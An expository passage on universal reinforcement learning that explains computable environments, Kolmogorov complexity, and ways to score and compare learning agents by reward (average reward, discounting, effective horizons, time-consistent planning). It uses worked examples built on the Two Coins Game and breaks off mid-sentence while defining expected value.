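# Comparing Learning Agents by Reward in Computable Environments: The Universal Reinforcement Learning Framework

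## Agents, environments and what makes an environment computable

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of learning agents, which are programs that act in a world they do not know in advance and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. In its basic setting, universal reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to the world, which returns observations and numerical rewards. The setting assumes little else about the world except that some computer program could calculate the probabilities of these responses. To compare two agents in an unknown world of this kind, we have to settle how agent and world interact, how to score a run, how to average over chance, which worlds to include and how to weight them, and what score was attainable. The interaction and the choice of worlds come first.

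The theory began with a simpler problem, predicting a sequence without influencing it. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the programs that make a general-purpose computer print them. The underlying idea is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at it independently, although Solomonoff was first, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Solomonoff's method suits weather forecasting but does not cover chess, where the next position depends on the player's own move. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined Solomonoff's prior with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects unfold over time. The result was an ideal but incomputable agent, later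 named AIXI. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the theory at length, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used it to define a single score for any agent. The textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains the background mathematics more gently and adds two decades of later results, including approximations that run on real computers.

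### One cycle of interaction

Time runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$, a symbol from a finite set such as left, right, up and down. The environment answers with a percept $e_k = (o_k, r_k)$. The observation $o_k$ may be anything from a single symbol to a camera image, while the reward $r_k$ is a number, which Legg and Hutter keep between 0 and 1. Then cycle $k+1$ starts. Everything exchanged before cycle $k$ makes up the history

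$$h_{<k} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{k-1} e_{k-1}.$$

Here the agent moves first, as in Hutter's original report. That report uses the word "credit" where later texts use "reward". Legg and Hutter have the environment move first, which shifts the indices but makes no substantive difference.

An agent is a rule, also called a policy, for choosing the next action. Since the rule may involve chance, it is written as a conditional probability, $\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$, the probability of action $a_k$ given the whole history so far. A deterministic agent puts probability 1 on one action after every history. The environment is also a conditional probability, $\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$, the probability of percept $e_k$ given the history and the action just taken. A percept may depend on anything that came before it but not on later actions, and Hutter calls probabilities with this property "chronological".

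The agent and the environment are nearly symmetric so far, except that the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible and the environment has no such goal. Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an arbitrary agent what to achieve. Building the goal into the agent would limit each agent to one task, and explaining it in language would presuppose that the agent understands language. They chose the method of an animal trainer, who rewards only some behaviour. The environment therefore contains the task, and a complete specification of $\mu$ also specifies what counts as success. Legg and Hutter acknowledge a drawback of this method when they discuss animal tests. An agent has to find out what the task is as well as perform it, and a low score does not distinguish between the two failures.

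The Two Coins Game, from the same paper, illustrates these definitions. A player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth one dollar together, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 1 or 0. With fair coins, the following table defines the environment in every cycle, whatever the history.

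| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | probability 1/4, reward 1 | probability 1/2, reward 0 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | probability 1/2, reward 1 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | probability 1/4, reward 0 | probability 1/2, reward 0 | probability 1/4, reward 1 | 1/4 |

(The formula that Legg and Hutter print for this game contains a slip. It gives each losing percept the entire probability of losing, so that the probabilities after a guess of 0 add up to 7/4. The table divides that probability between the two losing percepts.)

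Two of the four equally likely outcomes of the coin tosses have exactly one head, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns a reward with probability 1/2 in each cycle. Over 1,000 cycles it collects about 500 rewards, with a standard deviation of about 16. No other policy has a higher expected reward, because past tosses carry no information about the next one, and an agent that mixes its guesses has a success rate that is a weighted average of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the probabilities of being right when guessing 0, 1 and 2.

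A second agent counts heads, estimates how biased the coins are and guesses the most likely number. With fair coins it can at best match the first agent, and it may lose a few early rewards while its estimate is still poor. If each coin instead lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and one head with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. The agent that always guesses 1 then earns reward in 32% of cycles, while the one that counts approaches 64%. Guessing 2 is better than guessing 1 when the probability of heads is above 2/3, and guessing 0 is better when it is below 1/3. Which agent does better therefore depends on the environment, and when the environment isn't known beforehand, comparing them requires specifying which environments are possible. Both agents must also face the same $\mu$ through the same actions and percepts, because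 otherwise their rewards don't measure the same thing.

### Histories in place of states

Most work on reinforcement learning uses a narrower model, the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. Chess nearly fits this model, since the position (with a few extras such as castling rights) determines what can happen next, however the players reached it. Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, a web demonstration of universal agents, that widely used learning methods such as Q-learning generally assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states.

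A small change to the Two Coins Game takes it out of this class. Suppose that after any three correct guesses in a row, the house secretly uses two-headed coins for one toss and then restarts its count. The best guess after such a streak is 2, which is certain to be rewarded. An agent that decides from the latest percept alone sees "one head, reward 1" and cannot tell the third correct guess from the first, because that information is only in the history. Adding the length of the streak to the state repairs the Markov model, but this requires already knowing that streaks matter, which is the sort of thing a learner in an unknown world has to discover.

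Hutter's solution is to use the complete history as the state. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* explains that the agent then need not see the whole situation, the rules may change over time, and no summary of the past has to suffice. But because a history only ever grows, every state occurs at most once in an agent's lifetime, so a learner can't visit a state fifty times and average what followed, as it could in a small Markov process. Experience helps only if the learner assumes that different histories share some regularity that links the tosses already seen with the next one. The restriction to computable environments gives "regularity" an exact meaning.

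### Machines, probabilities and program length

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has an unbounded tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, where to move and which state comes next. Two rules are enough to fill a blank tape with 010101…. In state A, the machine writes 0, steps right and goes to state B; in state B, it writes 1, steps right and goes to state A. A universal Turing machine takes a program, which is the rule table of any other machine coded as a string of bits, and does what that machine would do. A laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is limited.

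Hutter's 2000 report models the interaction as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent's machine writes its actions on one tape for the environment's machine to read, and the environment's machine writes percepts on the other for the agent's machine to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. All tapes start out empty. If neither machine uses chance, the pair produces exactly one history, which one could in principle work out in advance from the two programs. In the modified coin game, the environment's work tape would hold the house's count of correct guesses, which affects what the agent receives but never appears in a percept.

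When an environment involves chance, it is computable if some Turing machine can take any history, action and possible percept, along with any desired accuracy, and print the probability $\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$ to that accuracy. The probabilities need not be rational. Suppose each of two coins lands heads with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.707. The probability of two heads is then exactly 1/2, and the probability of one head is $\sqrt{2} - 1$, whose decimal digits never end or repeat. A machine can't print all of those digits, but it can print as many as requested, such as 0.414 or 0.414214, which is all the definition requires.

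A computable environment can still be unpredictable, because the definition requires a program to compute only the probabilities of outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. A fair coin is computable because a program can print 1/2 whatever the history. But with probability 1, no program prints the sequence of heads and tails that the coin actually produces. A given program prints at most one infinite sequence, and the chance that the coin agrees with it for $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Each program therefore has probability zero of matching the coin's whole sequence. Programs can be listed in order of length, so there are only countably many of them, and countably many probabilities of zero add up to zero.

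How much regularity an environment has is a question of program length. Fix one universal machine $U$ as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop with a 40-bit counter prints it. Most strings cannot be shortened nearly as much. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. $K$ varies somewhat with the choice of reference machine, and no program can compute it in general. A search may find ever shorter programs for $x$, but some of the still shorter candidates may keep running, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually print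 $x$.

The reference machine is a prefix machine, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends. A code with the same property can record the fair Two Coins Game compactly, using 0 for one head, 10 for no heads and 11 for two heads. Half of the cycles then take one bit and the other half take two, an average of 1.5, and no code does noticeably better for a typical run. The complexity of a record of the outcomes therefore grows by roughly 1.5 bits per cycle, reaching about 1,500 bits after 1,000 cycles, while the environment that produces them has the same short program however long the run.

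Legg and Hutter define the complexity of an environment by arranging environments in a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3, \dots$ and setting $K(\mu_i)$ equal to the complexity of the index $i$ written in binary. Any program that prints such a list must include some semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. $K$ is low for an environment with a short description and high for one full of arbitrary detail. An environment's complexity does not determine how hard it is to do well in. Legg and Hutter describe a very intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does.

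### Why exactly the computable environments

Legg and Hutter admit only computable environments, rather than every possible assignment of conditional probabilities to percepts. Their reasons already apply to a single coin, whose probability of heads can be any real number between 0 and 1. There are uncountably many such numbers but only countably many programs, so nearly all of these coins have no finite description. Nobody could state which of them an agent was facing or run the test on a computer. Most environments in the unrestricted class would also be infinitely complex and offer a learner little structure to pick up.

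Countability also matters because comparing agents across many environments requires giving each environment a positive weight, and these weights must have a finite sum. The sum of uncountably many positive weights is always infinite, but a countable list of environments can be given the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

The restriction to computable environments excludes even some deterministic ones. One example is a quiz in which the agent must say, in cycle $k$, whether the $k$-th program on a list of all programs ever stops running, and receives reward 1 for the right answer. Each question has a definite answer, but no Turing machine answers all of them correctly, so no machine can compute the rewards and the environment is not computable.

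One might want a smaller class than the computable environments, because some of them have programs that would need longer than the age of the universe to produce a single percept. The testability that Legg and Hutter ask for is therefore only testability in principle. They considered a narrower proposal by W. D. Smith, who allowed only problems that a machine can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They objected that such a limit may be sensible in practice but does not belong in a definition, because an agent that could sometimes solve harder problems would surely deserve credit for it. That is a fair reply if the aim is to define general ability, but it is less persuasive for someone who must compare two programs in limited time and will have to restrict the class somehow.

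A test environment written as a program is computable by construction. For the physical world, computability is an empirical claim that a Turing machine could calculate, to any accuracy, the probabilities of future events given the past and the agent's actions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the theory's only assumption about the environment. Legg and Hutter defend it by pointing out that no law of standard physics is incomputable in this sense. Chaotic systems can be extremely hard to calculate, but they are still computable. Quantum theory predicts probabilities, and as with the coin, only the probabilities need to be computable. Quantum computers may be faster than Turing machines at some tasks, but a Turing machine could compute anything they can, given enough time.

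Hutter goes further on his page for the 2005 book, where he says modern physics provides "strong evidence" that the assumption holds for the relevant aspects of the world. The 2007 wording, that nobody has found an incomputable process, is more careful and easier to defend. Legg and Hutter add two fallbacks. If someone did find such a process, theorists could rebuild the framework on the richer model of computation that would presumably follow. And because all known physics is computable, a computable approximation of the world would still be very accurate over a huge range of situations.

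For runs of limited length, the second fallback hardly depends on physics. Actions and percepts come from finite sets, so there are only finitely many histories of a given length, and a program can store a table of probabilities for all of them. Some computable environment can therefore imitate any environment to any desired accuracy for any finite number of cycles, but the program may have to be very long. In the Two Coins Game, there are nine combinations of guess and outcome per cycle, so a table for ten cycles has to cover $9^{10}$ histories, about 3.5 billion, although the fair game itself needs only three rows. Requiring environments to be computable therefore excludes almost nothing over a finite run, and the result of a comparison depends on how much less weight it gives to environments that need such tables than to those with short programs.

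## Scoring a single run: reward frequency, total reward and discounting

Once an agent has interacted with an environment for a while, the history contains a sequence of rewards $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$, each between 0 and 1. Comparing two agents requires turning each such sequence into a number. (Chance may produce a different sequence in another run, which calls for an expectation over runs, but there has to be a score for one run before anyone can average it.) The simplest score is the total reward over the first $m$ cycles, or equivalently the average reward per cycle:

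$$U_{1m} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}.$$

When every reward is 0 or 1, the sum counts the rewarded cycles, so $U_{1m}$ is the reward frequency. A player who guesses correctly in 480 of 1,000 cycles of the Two Coins Game has a reward frequency of 0.48. If rewards run from $a$ to $b$, replacing each $r$ by $(r-a)/(b-a)$ rescales them to the range 0 to 1 without changing the order of the agents.

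The length $m$ of a run can decide which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter describe an agent, A, that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another agent, B, spends its first 80 cycles trying out actions, averages only 0.2 during that time, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles A has about 90 and B has $80 \times 0.2 + 20 = 36$. If we ignore the few cycles that A needs to get started, then after $m \geq 80$ cycles A has $0.9m$ and B has $16 + (m - 80) = m - 64$. The totals are equal at cycle 640, where both agents have 576. A therefore ranks first in a test of 500 cycles, but after 1,000 cycles B leads by 936 to 900.

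### Frequencies that never settle

If there is no reason to stop at a particular cycle, it is natural to let $m$ grow without end and compare the limits of the averages. A's average approaches 0.9 and B's approaches 1.0, so B wins. But some averages have no limit. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of a sequence made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The table compares it with a learner whose rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, so its reward frequency stays close to 1/2.

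| After cycle | Rewards with doubling runs | Frequency | Rewards when alternating | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 4 | doubling runs |
| 15 | 5 | 1/3 | 8 | alternating |
| 31 | 21 | 21/31 ≈ 0.677 | 16 | doubling runs |
| 63 | 21 | 1/3 | 32 | alternating |
| 127 | 85 | 85/127 ≈ 0.669 | 64 | doubling runs |

The frequency is exactly 1/3 at the end of every run of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the end of successive runs of 1s. The two learners are tied at cycles 10, 20, 42, 84 and 170, and the lead changes around each of these points. Running the test for longer never settles the ranking, because the lead keeps changing, with each change taking about twice as long to arrive as the one before.

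The swings persist because each run is one cycle longer than all earlier runs combined, so a single run can always change the average substantially. If the runs instead have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the average converges to 1/2. For example, the hundredth run comes after 4,950 cycles and lasts only 100, so it lowers the frequency only from 0.505 to 0.495.

Two numbers still exist when the limit does not. The lower limit is the value approached by the lowest average still to come,

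$$\underline{U}_{1\infty} = \lim_{m\to\infty}\, \inf_{n \geq m} U_{1n},$$

and the upper limit $\overline{U}_{1\infty}$ is the same with the highest average in place of the lowest. For the doubling runs they are 1/3 and 2/3. The ordinary limit exists exactly when the two coincide. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, and Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, both score agents by the lower limit, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a kind of worst case. By that rule the alternating learner wins, 1/2 to 1/3, and by the upper limit it loses, 1/2 to 2/3.

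Neither rule can separate every pair of agents. Suppose an environment rewards "left" in cycle 1, "right" in cycles 2 and 3, "left" in cycles 4 to 7, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. A short program can compute this environment. An agent that always goes left is rewarded in the "left" blocks, and one that always goes right is rewarded in the others. Both agents' reward frequencies have lower limit 1/3 and upper limit 2/3, even though one or the other is repeatedly ahead by about a third of all the cycles played so far.

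### What the long-run average leaves out

Even where the limit exists, no finite stretch of failure affects it. If B explored for 80 million cycles instead of 80, its long-run average would still be 1.0 and it would still beat A. Kumar and colleagues describe two agents that are identical except that one repeats the same action for its first 10,000 steps and does very badly. Both get the same score, because a fixed loss divided by $m$ approaches zero as $m$ grows.

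Kumar and colleagues suspect that this often matters little. Their example is an agent that chooses between two coins of unknown bias, where each coin has a fixed chance in every step of being swapped for a new one. A slow learner falls behind again after every swap, which lowers its long-run average. This is a reasonable reply for environments that keep changing. But many computable environments have only one thing to learn, such as the ordinary biased coins of the Two Coins Game, and in those, learning it quickly does not raise the long-run average.

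The limit can also favour endless delay. In an example from Hutter's 2006 paper, action $a$ never gives any reward. The first use of action $b$ gives $(k-1)/k$ if it comes in cycle $k$, and there is no reward after that. Choosing $b$ for the first time therefore earns 1/2 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100. For a lifetime of $m$ cycles, the best plan is to wait until the last cycle to choose $b$. As $m$ grows, these plans approach a policy that always chooses $a$ and earns nothing. The infinite average does not solve this problem, because it is zero for every policy here, including one that earns 0.99.

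Delay can be a problem even when the reward doesn't come all at once. Hutter's 2000 report describes an environment where the best plan for a lifetime of $T$ cycles is to output 0 for $r$ cycles and then 1 for the remaining $r^2$, so that $r + r^2 = T$. The wait is 10 cycles for a lifetime of 110 and 100 cycles for a lifetime of 10,100. As the lifetime grows, the wait becomes a smaller share of it but increases without limit, so an agent with an infinite lifetime again has no sensible plan.

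### Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

One way to avoid these limits is to fix $m$ in advance and score the total reward up to that cycle. If the agent does run for $m$ cycles, this measures exactly what it earns. Tests on computers have to stop at some point in any case. Hutter objects that the lifetime is often unknown, because people tend to run a system longer when it performs well. The total also treats early and late rewards alike, so 100 rewards at the start of a run of 1,000 cycles count the same as 100 at the end. In an early paper, Hutter considered choosing an enormous lifetime with a short description, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. He was unsure whether the choice would prove to be a minor detail or a central problem.

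The $m$ needed to reflect long-run performance depends on the policies. Dong and colleagues define the reward averaging time of a policy as the smallest number $\tau$ for which its expected average over $T$ cycles, starting from any history, differs from its long-run average by at most $\tau/T$. For A, taken as earning 0.9 from the start, $\tau$ is 0. For B it is 64, the reward B loses while exploring. B's average after $T$ cycles is therefore at least $1 - 64/T$, which exceeds 0.9 once $T$ is above 640, in agreement with the totals. The doubling runs have no finite $\tau$, because for any fixed $\tau$ some run keeps the average far from 1/3 for longer than $\tau$ allows.

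A moving horizon does not require a lifetime, because in every cycle the agent plans only for the next $h$ cycles, much as a chess program searches a few moves ahead and estimates the rest. In the delay example with $h = 2$, an agent in cycle 2 can take $b$ now for 1/2 or wait one cycle for 2/3, so it waits. In cycle 3 it can take the 2/3 or wait one more cycle for 3/4, so it waits again. Because it abandons its plan to take $b$ in every cycle, it earns nothing.

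Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly when this happens. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent in cycle $k$ gives to the reward of cycle $t$. Its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq k.$$

In other words, the relative weight of any two future cycles must not change as they come closer. The moving horizon violates this condition. With $h = 2$, an agent in cycle 1 gives weight 1 to cycle 2 and weight 0 to cycle 3, but in cycle 2 it gives both weight 1. A fixed lifetime satisfies the condition, since every cycle up to $m$ has weight 1 at all times.

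Lattimore and Hutter point out that game programs with a fixed search depth seldom run into serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving the longer the agent waits. Inconsistency creates a more basic difficulty for scoring a run, because an inconsistent agent has a different standard in each cycle and it is unclear which one should apply to the whole run.

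### Discounts and how far they look ahead

Discounting gives every cycle a positive weight $\gamma_i$ and makes the weights small enough for their sum to be finite. If $\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \dots$ is the weight remaining from cycle $k$ on, the value of the rewards from that cycle is

$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k} \sum_{i=k}^{\infty} \gamma_i r_i.$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle has value 0.9 whatever the weights are. The score for a run from its beginning is $V_1$. Discounts of this form satisfy the consistency condition because each weight belongs to a particular cycle and the agent never revises it.

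Many discounts in economics instead depend on the delay between now and the reward. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, yet 30 days later prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights, $1/(1 + \kappa n)$ for a delay of $n$ days, reproduce this. With $\kappa = 1$, the \$110 is at first worth $110/32 \approx 3.4$ and the \$100 is worth $100/31 \approx 3.2$, but 30 days later they are worth $110/2 = 55$ and 100. If the weight depends only on delay, the only consistent choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_i = \gamma^i$, as the economist Robert Strotz first showed in 1955. Rewards at delays $n+1$ and $n$ are at delays $n$ and $n-1$ one cycle later. The ratio of their weights must stay the same, so every extra cycle of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor $\gamma$. Consistency seems to help learning in practice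 too. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a learning method that handles general discounts consistently reaches high returns faster than an earlier one that does not.

A discount's effective horizon measures how patient it is. The horizon is the smallest $h$ for which $\Gamma_{k+h} \leq \frac{1}{2}\Gamma_k$, so about half of the remaining weight lies in the next $h$ cycles. The table follows Hutter's 2006 paper, with the numbers calculated for cycle 1,000.

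| Discount | Weight of cycle $i$ | Weight left, $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | At cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to $m$, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | half the cycles left | about 4,500 for $m$ = 10,000 |
| Geometric | $\gamma^i$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | 14 for $\gamma$ = 0.95 |
| Quadratic | $1/(i(i+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | 1,000 |
| Power, exponent 3/2 | $i^{-3/2}$ | about $2/\sqrt{k}$ | about $3k$ | about 3,000 |
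| Near-harmonic | $1/(i \ln^2 i)$ | about $1/\ln k$ | about $k^2$ | about 1,000,000 |

(Legg and Hutter use the name "near-harmonic" for the quadratic discount. They also give the geometric horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 cycles for $\gamma = 0.95$ and covers about 64% of the weight instead of half.)

Using half the weight to define the horizon is a convenient convention. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalizes the horizon to the number of cycles that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a horizon of 90 cycles at any age. The quadratic discount has a horizon of $99k$ cycles in cycle $k$, which is 9,900 cycles for an agent in cycle 100.

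Geometric discounting is by far the most common choice. It is easy to calculate and corresponds to a fixed interest rate, or to an agent that has a probability $1-\gamma$ of dying in each cycle. But its horizon never grows. Legg and Hutter calculate that with $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward of 0.7 counts for 0.42 after 10 cycles and for about 0.004 after 100. They object that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A value of $\gamma$ closer to 1 gives a longer horizon, but it is still fixed, and raising $\gamma$ as the agent ages makes its plans inconsistent.

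For A and B, the choice of $\gamma$ decides the winner. Spread B's early rewards evenly over its 80 cycles of exploration. The share of weight after cycle 80 is $\gamma^{80}$, so B's value from the start is

$$0.2\,(1 - \gamma^{80}) + \gamma^{80} = 0.2 + 0.8\,\gamma^{80}.$$

B's value exceeds 0.9 only if $\gamma^{80} > 7/8$, so $\gamma$ must be greater than about 0.9983 and the effective horizon longer than about 415 cycles. It is 0.21 when $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.94 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

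One response is to ask which agent does better for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Kumar and colleagues mention such a criterion, Blackwell optimality, as a supplement to the long-run average. It ranks B above A and distinguishes two agents that differ only in their first 10,000 steps. It still fails to rank the doubling runs against the alternating ones, because which sequence scores higher keeps changing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, though the margins are tiny.

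The quadratic discount has no $\gamma$ to choose, and its horizon equals the agent's age. Hutter recommends it and remarks that people of age $k$ years seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) likewise considers power discounts effective because they combine consistent plans with a growing horizon. Growing horizons also matter for some guarantees about what an agent eventually learns. In his 2000 report, however, Hutter conceded that such a discount might be enough for all practical needs but objected to building in any limit on foresight from the start. He also observed that every damping of future rewards introduces some time scale.

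Scoring a whole run with quadratic weights avoids choosing a horizon, but someone still has to choose the cycle from which to judge, and the ranking of A and B depends on that choice. An agent in cycle 1 has a horizon of one cycle. The weight of cycle 1 is 1/2, the first nine cycles carry 90% of the total, and everything after cycle 80 carries 1/81. B's value from the start is therefore $0.2 + 0.8/81 \approx 0.21$, and A wins easily. Seen from a later cycle $k \leq 81$, B's value is $0.2 + 0.8k/81$, which passes 0.9 at $k = 71$.

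An agent can also be scored by a different rule from the one it uses internally. Dong and colleagues judge their agent by its average reward, but the agent plans with a geometric discount that it gradually raises towards 1. Two agents with different internal discounts can be compared fairly if the same external score applies to both.

### Environments with a limited total reward

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence without a free parameter for patience. They therefore leave the rewards unweighted and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the run and whatever the agent does:

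$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i \leq 1.$$

The total is then always finite, so no discount is needed. The environment determines how much early and late rewards count, just as it determines which behaviour earns them.

A and B cannot keep their original rewards under this rule, because 0.9 in every cycle adds up to infinity. An environment could give them a thousandth of those rewards for 1,000 cycles and then stop. A's total is then 0.9 and B's is 0.936, so B wins. Another environment could multiply the original reward of cycle $i$ by $2^{-i}$, which makes the totals 0.9 for A and barely more than 0.2 for B. Both environments are admissible, so how much the overall comparison favours patience depends on how much weight each environment has.

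Lattimore and Hutter find this approach elegant and point out that it can express much more complicated preferences about time than a list of discount weights. An environment might reward patience in one task and speed in another. But a discount gives the person in charge an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is, and that control disappears if the environments determine all preferences about time.

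A bounded total does not remove the problem of endless delay either. The environment that gives a reward of $(k-1)/k$ for first acting in cycle $k$ never gives more than 1, so it is admissible. Waiting longer always earns more, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy attains the highest possible total. Two given agents can still be compared, since one that acts in cycle 100 earns 0.99 and one that acts in cycle 10 earns 0.9. But an agent can't be compared with a best policy, because none exists here. Discounting produces a best policy, which acts in the fifth cycle with $\gamma = 0.95$ and in the second with quadratic weights.

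### When average and discounted value agree

Average reward and discounted value can rank agents differently, but Hutter's 2006 paper shows that their long-run limits are equal if both exist. The first is the limit of the average reward $U_{1m}$ as the run gets longer. The second is the limit of $V_k$, the discounted value of rewards still to come, as $k$ grows. The result requires that the discount weights have a finite sum and never increase from one cycle to the next. It assumes nothing about the environment except that rewards are bounded, so the environment need not be a Markov decision process.

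How fast the horizon grows determines whether the existence of one limit guarantees the other. Hutter measures this growth with the "quasi-horizon" $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if every cycle used as much as the current one. It is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for geometric discounting and $k+1$ for quadratic discounting. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to $k$, a limiting average implies a limiting discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, a limiting discounted value implies a limiting average. Quadratic and other power discounts meet both conditions, so either both limits exist or neither does.

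Rewards that come in alternating blocks of 0s and 1s show why. The average converges only if each block is short compared with the history before it, since otherwise a single block can shift the average noticeably. The discounted value converges only if each block is short compared with the horizon, since otherwise the current block dominates. When the horizon grows at least as fast as the history, blocks that are short compared with the history are also short compared with the horizon. When the horizon grows no faster than the history, blocks that are short compared with the horizon are also short compared with the history.

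The proof for fast-growing horizons rewrites the discounted value in terms of averages:

$$V_k = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k} \sum_{j=k}^{\infty} (\gamma_j - \gamma_{j+1}) \left[\, j\,U_{1j} - (k-1)\,U_{1,k-1} \right].$$

The bracket is the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $j$. If all averages from cycle $k-1$ on are within $\varepsilon$ of some number $\alpha$, then $V_k$ is within $(1 + 2k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k)\,\varepsilon$ of $\alpha$. For the quadratic discount, $k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$ is always below 1, so the error is at most $3\varepsilon$ and goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. For the geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is $101\varepsilon$ at cycle 1,000 and $1{,}001\varepsilon$ at cycle 10,000, and it keeps growing. The proof in the other direction writes the average as a mixture of discounted values, and that bound breaks down when the horizon grows too quickly.

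With geometric discounting, the value of a run may not converge even when its average reward does. The average of the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … approaches 1/2, but the discounted value is $1/(1+\gamma)$ just before a reward of 1 and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ just before a 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it alternates forever between about 0.513 and 0.487. The swings are much larger if the 1s and 0s come in alternating runs of lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The average still approaches 1/2, but the runs eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so the discounted value gets arbitrarily close to 1 at the start of a run of 1s and to 0 at the start of a run of 0s.

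The sequence with doubling runs is a counterexample in the other direction. Its average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, but its value under the near-harmonic discount settles at 1/2. At cycle 1,000 that discount's horizon reaches to about cycle 1,000,000 and covers about ten runs, and neighbouring runs have almost equal weight. The doubling and alternating learners therefore tie in the long run under this discount. Under the quadratic discount, the value is $1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + \dots = 2/3$ at the start of a run of 1s and 1/3 at the start of a run of 0s, so the lead keeps changing between the two learners, as it did with the average.

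Hutter also proves that neither growth condition can be weakened, because for any non-increasing discount that violates one of them, the corresponding implication fails for some reward sequence. The requirement that weights never increase is also needed. For example, if every odd cycle gives reward 1 but has weight 0, and every even cycle gives reward 0 and has positive weight, the discounted value is always 0 while the average reward approaches 1/2.

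The agreement concerns only rewards still to come late in a run, so it doesn't account for the early rewards that the average ignores. From cycle 81 on, B's discounted value is 1.0 and A's is 0.9 under every discount. Neither long-run limit would change if B had earned nothing in its first 10,000 cycles, but the quadratic value from cycle 1 depends almost entirely on those cycles, which carry 99.99% of the weight.

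## Computing expected reward in one environment

An agent's expected score in one environment is an average over all possible runs, in which each run counts in proportion to its probability. Multiplying the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ gives to the actions by those that the environment $\mu$ gives to the percepts yields the probability of the history $h_{1:m}$ of the first $m$ cycles:

$$\mu^\pi(h_{1:m}) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\; \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

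Suppose an agent in the fair Two Coins Game picks each of the three guesses with probability 1/3. The history in which it guesses 1 and sees one head, then guesses 2 and sees no heads, has probability $1/3 \times 1/2 \times 1/3 \times 1/4 = 1/72$. For an agent that always guesses 1, the same history has probability 0.

The value of a policy is its expected score under these probabilities. If the score is the total reward, then

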